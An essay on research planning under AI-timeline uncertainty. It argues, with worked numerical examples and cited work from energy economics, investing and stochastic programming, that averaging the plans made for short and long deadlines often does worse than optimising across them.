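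Agent foundations, the general theory of how agents form goals and make decisions, is among the slowest kinds of alignment research to become useful. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, contrasts it with interpretability of language models and AI control (ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned), which could plausibly be useful soon. If humans had to do all the work, some slow research could not be put to practical use for decades.

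### When quick work keeps some of its value

Let p be the probability of the short deadline and q the share of effort that goes to quick research. If the deadline is short, slow research is worthless. If it is long, a unit of quick research is worth a fraction τ of a unit of slow research. With logarithmic returns, the expected value is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q + τq).

Its slope is zero when q = p/(1 − τ). Since q can't exceed 1, the best share for quick research is

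min(1, p/(1 − τ)).

The blend sets q equal to p whatever τ is. If τ is below 1, someone who knew the deadline was long would do only slow research, so neither scenario plan depends on how well quick research transfers.

If p is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the best share for quick research is 83%, whereas the blend gives it 50%. The optimised plan could do as well as the blend on a budget 8% smaller. Although it puts only 17% of effort into slow research, part of the quick research transfers, so research worth 50% of the budget counts if the deadline is long. An equal split with no transfer would give the same amount. Under the blend, research worth 70% of the budget counts if the deadline is long, but only 50% if it is short.

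In the ten-person team's case, quick work was worth a third as much as slow work under the long deadline (τ = 1/3), and the chance of the short deadline was 0.4 (p = 0.4). The best number of people on quick work was ten when each extra person added as much as the last. With logarithmic returns it is six, but the blend assigns four. Under logarithmic returns, all the effort should go to quick work once p + τ is at least 1.

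### How well does quick research transfer?

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five or more years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines. One of his reasons was that this work should transfer pretty well to longer timelines, while transfer in the other direction tends to look worse in practice.

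They also disagree about dates. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, and Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research in that time at 50%. Here both figures stand for the chance of a short deadline, although they refer to different events. If τ is 0.5, the best share for quick research is 40% at Ord's odds and 100% at Greenblatt's. If τ is 0.8, it is 100% at both. Two people with very different timelines could therefore agree on what to research if they agreed that quick work transfers well.

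τ may not be so high. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and recommends less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor expect that if superintelligence comes soon, it is especially likely to come from the current type of AI. A tool built for that type may be useless for a later one. In Wiblin's interview, Ord calls readable chains of thought, the words in which a model works through a problem, an extraordinary safety advantage. Methods for monitoring those words would lose most of their value if models stopped reasoning that way.

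Quick research could do harm if the deadline is long. Another reader replied to Greenblatt that AI companies have used short timelines to justify pushing the frontier forward. If quick research does harm, τ is negative and the best share for it is below p. With even odds and a τ of −0.25, the best share is 40%, so the blend's 50% is too high.

Part of the disagreement may be about what transfers. Researchers who switch to the slow work after an early date has passed bring their skills with them, but they start it late. τ measures only how much their earlier results transfer, which can be little even when their skills carry over.

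Google DeepMind's experience illustrates the difference, although its researchers moved from slow work to quick work. They found that their skills carried over well to other safety problems and their results less so. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. These helped uncover unexpected things, such as a model's hidden goal, but were no better than the simple method against test awareness. This is one team's judgment of its own work, but, at least for results, it fits Greenblatt's view that slow research transfers less well.

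### Handing unfinished work to AI

Slow research might still be useful under a short deadline if AI systems can finish it. Vladimir_Nesov argues that people could use even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to direct future AI systems towards a problem. Without one, they would have to rely more on the systems' judgment about what to study.

If slow research keeps a fraction σ of its value under the short deadline and quick research is worthless under the long one, the formula is the mirror image of the earlier one. The best share for slow research is (1 − p)/(1 − σ), up to a maximum of 1. When both kinds transfer, the best share for quick research is

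p/(1 − τ) − (1 − p)σ/(1 − σ),

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. The table gives some values for even odds, where the blend always puts 50% into quick research.

| τ (quick work under the long deadline) | σ (slow work under the short deadline) | Best share for quick research | Blending loss, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 83% | 8% |
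| 0.4 | 0.1 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 25% |

The blend is exactly right when the odds are even and transfer is equal in both directions, because the two corrections cancel. At other odds they don't cancel. For example, if the chance of the short deadline is 60% and both transfer fractions are 0.4, quick research should get 73% of the effort, but the blend gives it 60%.

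Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, estimated that short timelines probably make long-horizon research a tenth as useful, which corresponds to a σ of 0.1. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. Jurkovic replied that an agenda helps only if AI agents pursue it, and they may not if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it. The researcher John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that people outside the companies can use publicly available models for their own agendas. Others doubted that these outsiders would have enough computing power to compete.

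Even if σ is low on average, it may be much higher for some parts of an agenda. One commenter suggested that the most important things to have ready for a handover are a way to check whether an approach works and some idea of whether it is feasible. Jurkovic recommended leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. A theorist with short timelines might therefore spend the next year stating a problem precisely instead of trying to solve it. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, which the AI Futures Project considered likely in its November 2026 update, there may not be time for much more.

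### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some research can't go faster with more people, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If this research starts years late, more funding later can't make up the lost time.

Suppose a team of ten faces a deadline that is equally likely to be two or ten years away. A year of one person's quick work is worth 3 units if the deadline is near and nothing if it is far. Two kinds of slow work are useful only if the deadline is far. A new theory is worth 40 units, but only if two people work on it for all ten years. Ordinary slow work, such as collecting data, is worth 1 unit per person per year, whenever the team does it.

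The plan for the short deadline puts all ten people on quick work. The plan for the long deadline puts two on the theory and eight on ordinary slow work. The blend therefore puts five people on quick work, one on the theory and four on ordinary slow work. In every row of the table, the team moves to the best remaining plan if the deadline has not come after two years.

| First two years | Value if the deadline is short | Value if it is long | Expected value |
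|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the short deadline | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Plan for the long deadline | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Blend | 30 | 88 | 59 |
| Two people on the theory, eight on quick work | 48 | 104 | 76 |

The blend is worse than either scenario plan. Its one theorist does only half the necessary work in the first two years, so the theory can't be ready in time and the team gains nothing from working on it. The best policy fully staffs the theory from the first day and postpones all the ordinary slow work. No weighted average of the scenario plans can do this, because at any weight the long plan contributes four people to ordinary slow work for each one on the theory.

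This policy is best if the chance of the short deadline is anywhere between 25% and 67%, so the team doesn't have to revise it every time forecasts change. But if AI systems could later speed up the theory enough to make up the two lost years, the team should put all ten people on quick work first and start the theory afterwards, which would be worth 82 units.

### Half-funded agendas

A theory that is worthless until it is finished has a threshold. Thresholds also matter when two projects compete for the same people. In the earlier example, each project needed seven of a team's ten people and was worth 100 units under its own deadline. Suppose the quick project is still worth 40 units if the deadline is long. At even odds, finishing the quick project is worth 70 units on average and finishing the slow one is worth 50, but the blend still finishes neither.

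The blend fails in this way whenever the chance of the short deadline is between 30% and 70%. Within that range, the team should finish the quick agenda if the chance is above 37.5% and the slow one if it is below. As with logarithmic returns, transfer makes quick work the better choice even when the long deadline is somewhat more likely, but here it isn't a reason to divide the team.

Averaging causes a similar problem when nobody knows which agendas will succeed. Suppose a project costs 10 units, has a 30% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A funder that knew the outcome would pay 10 if the project was going to succeed and nothing otherwise. Weighting these two plans by their probabilities gives a grant of 3, which may be too small to achieve anything. A funder that doesn't know the outcome should pay the full 10 if it can afford to, because the expected return is 30. If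 it can't afford every such project, it should fully fund some and reject the others.

### Research portfolios in energy

Energy economists have studied this kind of problem in more detail, because governments must divide research money between technologies without knowing which will become cheap. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015), in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, warn that the best decision under uncertainty is not necessarily an average of the best decisions under certainty, or even close to the best decision for a central case. They also note that very different probabilities sometimes lead to the same decision, while similar ones can lead to different decisions.

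Baker and Solak, in *Management of Energy Technology for Sustainability*, found that the best portfolio of energy projects changed very little when they varied climate policy and the risk of severe climate damage. They modeled a choice among projects in carbon capture, nuclear power and solar power, using experts' estimates of how likely each project is to succeed at a few set levels of funding. The best total investment was $5,303 million in 12 of 15 cases and less than $300 million lower in the other three, partly because some projects were clearly better than others. An average of the 15 totals would be very close to the best investment in any of the cases.

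This is the best evidence in favour of averaging research portfolios, but it has limits. Baker and Solak treated the projects' success as uncertain in every case, so none of the 15 portfolios was chosen as if the planner knew which research would work. The stability also did not hold under more extreme assumptions. With a small chance of very severe damage, the best investment fell to $2,696 million, and with a very low discount rate it rose to $21,132 million, the model's maximum. Near the best total, spending slightly too little cost more than spending slightly too much.

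A study of solar power comes much closer to testing a blend. Santen and Diaz Anadon, in *Balancing solar PV deployment and RD&D*, modelled a planner who decides once a decade until 2050 which power plants to build and how much to spend on solar research. After each decision, the planner learns how far the research has cut costs. For comparison, they drew 500 possible sets of research results, found the best plan for each with perfect foresight, and averaged the plans. They also checked that the resulting mix of power plants would work in practice.

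Without a limit on carbon emissions, the methods gave nearly the same answer, because solar power was not worth building. With a limit that halved emissions, the average spent too much on solar research in the first decade and too little in the second, compared with the optimised policy. In the second decade, it spent less than $304 million a year, while the optimised policy spent $1,127 million in the median case and $543 million even when the research results justified relatively little spending. In the third decade, the average built twice as much wind power as solar power, whereas the optimised policy built considerably more solar than wind.

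The second-decade error arises because a planner with foresight has nothing to learn from the first decade's results. The optimised policy spends a moderate amount at first, then much more once the results are in. Its initial spending is still above the usual level, because early research improves the chance of a large fall in costs later, which Santen and Diaz Anadon compare to a snowball. They did not report how much worse following the average would perform, so the size of the loss from blending is unknown.

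The advice to start moderately may not suit alignment research. The solar planner knows there will be a second decade in which to apply the lessons of the first, but an alignment planner may reach the deadline before the results come in. The problem that an averaged plan doesn't respond to results carries over more easily, because any research programme with several stages will produce some results before it ends.

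Those results can be hard to interpret. Mort Webster, an energy researcher at Pennsylvania State University, modeled two carbon-free technologies and found a case for early research into the more expensive one. The case grew stronger as the returns became more uncertain. In his model, poor early results were not necessarily a reason to stop. Google DeepMind likewise does not rule out that reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and still counts it as one bet among several. Plans made with foresight either continue such research to the end or never start it, so a team can't use their average to decide when to give up.

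## Should the weights be probabilities, stakes or something else?

Every blend so far has weighted each scenario plan by the probability of its deadline. These blends often did badly because the same amount of work mattered more under one deadline than under another, which probabilities don't reflect. Several writers on AI timelines therefore multiply each deadline's probability by its leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome if that deadline is correct. They mostly use these weights to choose between options, but a planner could also use them to average scenario plans.

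### Where effort changes the odds

Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, asked whether people should plan around the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the median date among futures in which alignment succeeds. Ladish leaned towards the second, which was about 30 years away, despite giving a 70% chance to AGI within 20 years. Ladish expected AGI to come later in the successful futures largely because people in them would have delayed it, for example by agreeing to hold off building it.

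One reader objected that this gives the most weight to the futures that need the least help, and proposed weighting each year t by

P(AGI in t) × (P(doom) − P(doom)²),

where P(doom) is the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in that year. The part in brackets equals P(doom) × (1 − P(doom)). It is 0.25 when doom and survival are equally likely, 0.09 when the chance of doom is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%.

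This is the slope of the same S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer used for the chance of success. Suppose humanity survives if alignment research reaches a certain quality, but nobody knows what quality that is. A little more research changes the outcome only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short. On this curve, falling just short is most likely when the odds of success are even. Another reader, Jackson Wagner, compared this to voting, which matters most in a close election. *Success without dignity*, a post about avoiding an AI takeover, argues that the world is now in this position, where things "could really go lots of different ways" and extra effort is most valuable.

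The table compares three ways of weighting a short deadline that has a probability of 60%. The chances of doom are invented.

| Weight on the short deadline | Optimist (doom 20% if short, 5% if long) | Pessimist (doom 95% if short, 80% if long) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 60% | 60% |
| Probability among futures that succeed | 56% | 27% |
| Probability times P(doom) × (1 − P(doom)) | 83% | 31% |

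The optimist and the pessimist agree about timelines and both think a short deadline is more dangerous, but they should focus on different deadlines. The optimist should focus on the short deadline because the long one will probably go well without help, while the pessimist should focus on the long deadline because the short one is nearly hopeless. Delaney lists both arguments, calling the first "firefighting" and the second "playing to your outs". When doom is very likely, the reader's formula gives almost the same weights as Ladish's approach, because nearly all the variation comes from the chance of survival.

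The formula assumes that a given amount of work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor under every deadline, and that survival is equally valuable under each. Other writers dispute both assumptions.

### A master's degree and the decisions that matter

In *Timelines to what?*, an essay on Coefficient Giving's blog, Trevor Levin (2026) uses leverage to decide whether someone should take a master's degree in public policy. The degree would occupy 2027 and 2028, and the graduate would then have 40% more impact each year through 2036 than without it. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two choices tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the impact.

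Levin replaces the single date with a distribution over when the most important decisions about AI are made. Some have probably been made already, and others will come after AI can do most research. The shares in the table are rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. Early work gets a higher multiplier because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to tell which companies, techniques and politicians will matter.

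| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage multipliers, the degree narrowly wins for the years to 2036: it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The multipliers raise the score for starting work to 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and leave the degree at 63, so starting work wins. Levin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a less powerful hose.

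Levin says the multipliers are "quite possibly" totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. But starting work at once is still better as long as the first multiplier is above 1.2, and the last one makes no difference because the degree has no effect after 2036. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the graduate's impact to be worth taking.

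The verdict is more sensitive to the first column. If the share of important decisions before 2029 were above about 17.5% instead of 15%, with the other shares reduced in proportion, the degree would lose even without the multipliers. Estimates like this can easily change that much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. The importance of early decisions need not rise as much, since Greenblatt places many of the important decisions well after that milestone.

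The calculation also counts work only towards decisions made in the same period. That suits policy advice better than research, because advice matters when someone is deciding, while research results from 2027 may still be useful in 2035.

### Leverage depends on the goal

MacAskill and Taylor, in their note for Forethought, accept that early work is more neglected and that short timelines carry a higher risk of takeover. They argue that two other quantities matter as well. The value of preventing a takeover is

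reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover,

and the value of improving the future in other ways is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover.

To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, each author multiplied four probabilities: that power does not become extremely concentrated, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that later moral reflection and bargaining go well. For the scenario in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, Taylor's figures were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21.

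| Date of fully automated AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much less likely to have influence. But a planner choosing between dates needs only the ratio between the estimates for those dates, and the two authors are closer on that. By Taylor's numbers, someone should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035. By MacAskill's, the threshold is 54%. Both comparisons leave out how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who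 can start immediately could reduce risk by that much more in 2027, but doubt that funders could.

The middle date does best because the short timeline has a greater risk of extreme power concentration, and the long one gives authoritarian governments more influence. Taylor put the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure of the numbers, and say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the two formulas more important than the estimates.

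Even with their correction, Levin's master's degree probably wouldn't be worthwhile for someone trying to prevent a takeover. If Levin's multiplier of 3 measures only how much risk a person can remove, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves 2.3 or 1.9, still well above 1.2.

The right weights could be different for someone trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup that uses AI. This work pays off only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, and MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid one on longer timelines. They are unsure whether such work can achieve more or less on longer timelines, and tentatively recommend focusing on dates around 2045. If it can achieve the same amount under every deadline, each deadline's weight should be its probability times the chance of avoiding a takeover under it. This is very close to the weighting by success that the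 reader criticised in Ladish's question, which is right for improving what comes after a potential catastrophe, though wrong for reducing the risk of one. Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay, was more sympathetic to the argument from this kind of work than to any other argument against focusing on short timelines, but did not agree that such work has more leverage on longer ones.

### Planning for the 30th percentile

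Delaney tentatively suggests planning around a single date, the 30th percentile of the timeline distribution. In Kokotajlo's distribution, which had a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, that would be early 2029. Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger. Short timelines are more neglected and easier to predict, and people can more easily switch from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones than the reverse. The reasons to focus on longer timelines are that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, some work has to happen in sequence, a later US administration may be more open to regulating AI, and the best futures may need more time to prepare for.

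There is a simple problem in which a percentile is exactly the right thing to plan for. Suppose a planner picks a target date, and each year by which the target is later than the deadline costs a, while each year by which it is earlier costs b. Moving the target a year later costs a if the deadline has already come by then, and saves b if it hasn't. The best target is where these balance, which is where the chance that the deadline has come equals

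b/(a + b).

The 30th percentile is therefore best if being a year late is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as being a year early. If the two are equally bad, the median is best.

Levin's weights imply something similar. Half of the leverage-weighted importance falls before early 2030, compared with only about 22% of the unweighted importance. Someone who planned for the midpoint of the weighted distribution would therefore be planning for roughly the 22nd percentile of the original one.

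But the right percentile depends on the decision. If the ten-person team can choose only once, it should do quick work when the chance of the short deadline is above 29%, so Delaney's rule is almost exactly right. If the team can switch to slow work after two years, it should start with quick work whenever that chance is above 9%. The senior researcher deciding whether to train a cohort should put it off only if that chance is above 67%, so using the 30th percentile would lead them to put off training far too often.

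Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and agrees that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines.

### Leverage changes with the plan

The exact condition for the best plan explains what leverage has to measure. If the payoffs are smooth and no limit gets in the way, the best plan x* satisfies

Σ p_s ∇f_s(x*) = 0,

where ∇f_s is the marginal value in scenario s, or how much the payoff changes with a small change in the plan. At the best plan, the probability-weighted gains from any small change exactly cancel the losses. If they didn't, the planner could do better by moving in the direction of the gains.

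In the staffing example, the two deadlines were equally likely. The best staff size was 20 people for the short deadline, with a curvature of 4, and 80 for the long one, with a curvature of 1. At the best overall plan of 32 people, removing one person would reduce the loss by about 4 × 12 = 48 units if the deadline is short and increase it by about 48 if it is long. At the blend of 50 people, removing one would reduce the loss by about 120 units under the short deadline and increase it by only 30 under the long one. The short deadline's leverage is therefore four times the long one's at the blend, and equal to it at the best plan.

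Stochastic programmers also express this condition with prices. They can give each scenario its own first decision and then require all of these decisions to be equal (*Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia*, 2019). A price in each scenario moves its plan towards the common one. *An Adaptive Sampling-based Progressive Hedging Algorithm for Stochastic Programming* (2024) includes a proof that the prices in an algorithm of this kind always add up to zero when the scenarios are equally likely. In the staffing example, a subsidy of 48 units per person under the short deadline and a charge of 48 under the long one would bring both scenario plans to 32 people. The original plans of 20 and 80 don't contain enough information to calculate these prices.

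Weights fixed in advance are therefore accurate only if the plan hardly changes leverage. That assumption is reasonable for one graduate choosing a career, and it holds when each extra person adds as much as the last, as in the ten-person team. It is much less reasonable for a large funder or a whole field.

In the formula with P(doom), for example, a deadline with a 30% chance of doom has more than twice the leverage at the margin of one with a 90% chance (0.21 against 0.09). But suppose a very large programme could make the odds of doom nine times smaller under either deadline. It would cut the 30% chance by 25 percentage points, to about 5%, and the 90% chance by 40 points, to 50%. If the deadlines are equally likely, a single researcher should focus on the deadline with the 30% chance, and the programme should focus on the other.

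Including neglectedness in the weights causes a different error. Suppose two deadlines are equally likely and equally important, each needs its own kind of work, and returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. If 20 people work on the short deadline and 80 on the long one, an extra person is four times as valuable on the short one. Probability times leverage then gives weights of 80% and 20%. These weights correctly favor the short deadline for the next person, but if the whole field followed them, 80 people would work on the short deadline and 20 on the long one, which is just as unbalanced as before. The best division is 50 people on each, where leverage is equal.

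Levin thinks the field's current allocation may not be far from the weighted shares of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Under logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to probability times stakes, so the multipliers used to calculate them shouldn't include neglectedness. If part of Levin's multiplier of 3 reflects how few people work on early scenarios now, the best share for those scenarios is below 44%, even though the next person should still work on them.

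### Scoring options and averaging plans

Levin uses the weights to score two options and picks the better one, which is sound if the scores are right. Using the same weights to average the plans for each scenario can still produce a bad plan.

For the ten-person team, choosing the right kind of work gains 5 units per person if the deadline is short and 3 − 1 = 2 if it is long. Multiplying these gains by the probabilities gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the weights are 62.5% and 37.5%. Averaging the scenario plans with these weights puts 6.25 people on quick work and has an expected value of 23 units, compared with 21.2 when the plans are weighted by probability alone. Choosing the option with the highest expected value would put all ten people on quick work, for 26 units.

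Better weights help most when the stakes are very unequal. If quick work under the short deadline were worth 500 units a person, a planner using the leverage weights would assign 9.9 people to it, compared with four under the ordinary blend. A planner who uses an average at all should therefore correct it for large differences in stakes.

No choice of weights can help when every scenario plan leaves out the best option. In the earlier example, the robust option is worth 10 under either of two equally likely scenarios, while every weighted average of the two specialised plans has an expected value of 5.05. Dividing people by weight can also leave every project understaffed. If two projects each need seven people, a team of ten that splits 62.5% to 37.5% finishes neither.

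Recourse changes the weights. If the ten-person team can switch after two years, starting with quick work loses only half a unit per person under the long deadline, so the weights become 87% and 13%. The weighted average plan then starts 8.7 people on quick work and is worth 32.8 units, compared with 35 for the optimised policy. But to find these weights, the team had to work out what starting with quick work and switching later was worth under the long deadline, and it could have used that value to score the policy directly.

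Levin's example also leaves out the graduate's option to work until 2029 and then decide whether to study. Suppose the important decisions from 2029 to 2032 are spread evenly over the four years. Studying in 2029 and 2030 would then score 90.5 with Levin's multipliers, barely more than the 90 for never studying. But suppose 2029 and 2030 are equally likely to contain no important decisions or twice as many as expected, and the graduate will know which by the start of 2029. Studying only if they contain none scores 96.5. Neither original option includes this policy, so no weighting of the two would produce it.

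## Is blending still a reasonable shortcut, and how can it be improved?

To use leverage weights, a planner must estimate the stakes under each deadline, which may be even harder than estimating the probabilities. A blend needs only a plan and a probability for each deadline, so a team can produce one in an afternoon. Defenders of blending can also argue that careful optimisation is wasted when the inputs are poor guesses, or that an average is the only plan that colleagues who disagree will all accept.

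### Simple rules and poor estimates

The best evidence that a simple rule can compete with optimisation comes from investing. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models for choosing an optimal portfolio with the 1/N rule, which splits money equally among N assets. They used seven datasets and judged each portfolio by its returns after the period used to choose it. No model consistently beat the 1/N rule on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

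The 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, is a blend if all the assets are equally likely to do best. An investor who knew which asset would do best would put everything into it, and the average of these plans is equal shares.

Optimised portfolios often do badly because small errors in the estimates can cause huge errors in the portfolio. *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the same study, gives the example of two nearly identical assets that both return 8% a year. The best portfolio holds half of each. But if the investor estimates 9% for one of them, the standard model puts 635% of the money into that asset and funds this by betting against the other. With 25 assets, the investor would need more than 3,000 months of data to expect this model to beat equal shares. In practice, investors use 60 or 120 months.

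*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributed the original result to short samples. It found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when return estimates came from longer samples or were otherwise plausible. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares in particular cases than before, but again none did so consistently.

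Alignment planners have no record of past deadlines, so their estimates are probably worse than an investor's. But their situation otherwise favours optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimisation to beat equal shares when there are few assets and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. A team usually has only a handful of options, and one may be several times as valuable as another. It also can't assign a negative number of people to a project, which rules out the most extreme mistakes. Unlike an investment, which earns half the profit with half the money, a project with half the staff may achieve nothing.

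Poor estimates are also usually better than none. In the example with staff targets of 20 and 80, the best plan was 32 people because the curvature was 4 under the short deadline and 1 under the long one. Suppose the 4 is a guess, and the true figure is equally likely to be 1 or 7. If it is 1, the blend of 50 people is the best plan and hiring 32 loses 162 units. If it is 7, the best plan is 27.5 people, so hiring 32 loses about 41 units and the blend loses 1,013. On average, hiring 32 loses about 101 units and the blend loses 506. A planner who thinks 4 is too high should lower the estimate instead of ignoring it. With a curvature of 2, for example, the best plan is 40 people.

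A similar compromise has had some success in investing. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) found that combining an equal split across assets with an estimated portfolio can beat the equal split alone when there are few assets.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Many people who plan with scenarios would rather not give them probabilities. Wallace, who gave the empty-building example, saw the difficulty of finding good probabilities as a practical objection to optimising under uncertainty, not one of principle. That difficulty is no reason to prefer a blend, which uses the same probabilities and is often more sensitive to them. For the ten-person team, the blend moves one person for each change of ten percentage points in the probability of the short deadline, while the optimised policy starts all ten on quick work whenever that probability is above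 9%.

Rockafellar and Wets let the weights represent each scenario's relative importance, which need not be its probability, and suggested varying them to see how much the plan changes. A planner who can't decide whether to give a scenario a weight of 30% or 60% can optimise once with each. If both produce the same first-stage decision, the planner doesn't have to choose between the weights yet.

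The main alternative to planning with probabilities is decision making under deep uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can then undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. Lempert recommends using many models and looking for robust solutions, which do acceptably well in a wide range of futures. The forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes such methods for AI. Planners would generate thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for only the one to three most likely, and would combine robust policies with plans to adapt.

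*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND. According to Think Tank Weekly's summary, it advises decision-makers to build up technical expertise, evaluations and monitoring, which are useful in many scenarios, instead of betting on particular dates.

A simple robust method is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. In the staffing example, that plan is to have 40 people, which loses 800 units under either deadline, while the blend loses 1,800 if the deadline is short. If the two deadlines are equally likely, the 40-person plan also has a lower expected loss than the blend, at 800 units compared with 1,125.

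But this method doesn't use probabilities even when the planner knows something about them. If the long deadline were 99% likely, the robust plan would still use 40 people, with an expected loss of 800. The blend would use about 79 people, with an expected loss of 71, close to the minimum of 69. Blending is often harmless when one scenario is nearly certain, but it can still lead to large losses if the stakes are very unequal.

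Robust planning can also lead to equal shares. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that the best portfolio approaches equal shares as an investor guards against ever larger errors in the model. It also notes that equal shares can beat an estimated portfolio while being far from the true best one. Equal division therefore makes most sense for a planner who knows almost nothing that distinguishes the options, which is not the position of someone who believes that quick work is much more useful under a short deadline.

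### A compromise between colleagues

A blend can also settle an argument. If one colleague wants 20 staff and another wants 80, both may accept 50 because each has moved the same distance. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal shares appeal to people as simple and fair. A fair compromise can be worth making even if it isn't the best plan, especially if someone would otherwise leave.

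But if colleagues disagree only about timelines, they can average their probabilities instead of their plans. Feng et al. describe a long-standing puzzle: a simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated ways of combining them. This evidence supports averaging beliefs about the deadline, but not the plans that follow from them.

Suppose the ten-person team has two leaders, who put the chance of the short deadline at 40% and 4%. The first would start everyone on quick work, and the second would start everyone on slow work. Averaging their plans puts five people on each. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 22%, at which all ten should start on quick work. At 22%, this policy is worth 30.5 units and the even split is worth about 27. The team might still choose the even split to keep both leaders happy, but it would give up about 3.5 units.

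Some compromises are bad for everyone. In the earlier example with a robust option, suppose one colleague is certain of the first scenario and the other is certain of the second. Each expects their own specialised option to yield 10.1 and the other to yield nothing, so both expect an even split to yield 5.05. Both expect the robust option to yield 10, so they would prefer it to the split, but they may never discuss it because it is nobody's first choice.

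Averaging also rewards exaggeration. The colleague who wants 20 staff can ask for none, which lowers the average from 50 to 40. The other can respond by asking for 100. If colleagues instead have to estimate what each option would achieve under each deadline, they can still exaggerate, but the others can at least question their estimates.

### Correcting the blend step by step

The algorithm that Rockafellar and Wets built to correct the blend is called progressive hedging. It works like this:

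1. Find the best plan for each scenario separately.
2. Average the plans, using the scenarios' weights.
3. Give each scenario a price for departing from the average. A scenario whose plan is above the average gets a charge on each extra unit, and one whose plan is below gets a subsidy.
4. Solve each scenario again with its price and an added penalty for moving away from the latest average. Then return to step 2, adjusting the existing prices each time.

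For the staffing example, let x̄ be the latest average, w_s the price in scenario s, and r the size of the penalty. In each round, the planner finds the number of staff x that minimises

½H_s(x − x_s)² + w_s x + ½r(x − x̄)².

The first term is the original loss, the second is the charge or subsidy, and the third keeps the new plan near the average. Setting the slope to zero gives

x = (H_s x_s − w_s + r x̄)/(H_s + r).

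The planner then averages the new plans and adds r times each plan's distance from the new average to that scenario's price.

The original plans are 20 people for the short deadline and 80 for the long one, so the average is 50. With r = 2, the price for the short deadline is 2 × (20 − 50) = −60, a subsidy of 60 units per person, and the price for the long deadline is 2 × (80 − 50) = 60, a charge of 60 units per person. In the first round, the new plan is (80 + 60 + 100)/6 = 40 people for the short deadline and (80 − 60 + 100)/3 = 40 for the long one.

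| Round | Plan for the short deadline | Plan for the long deadline | Average | Subsidy and charge after the round | Expected loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (blend) | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 405 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
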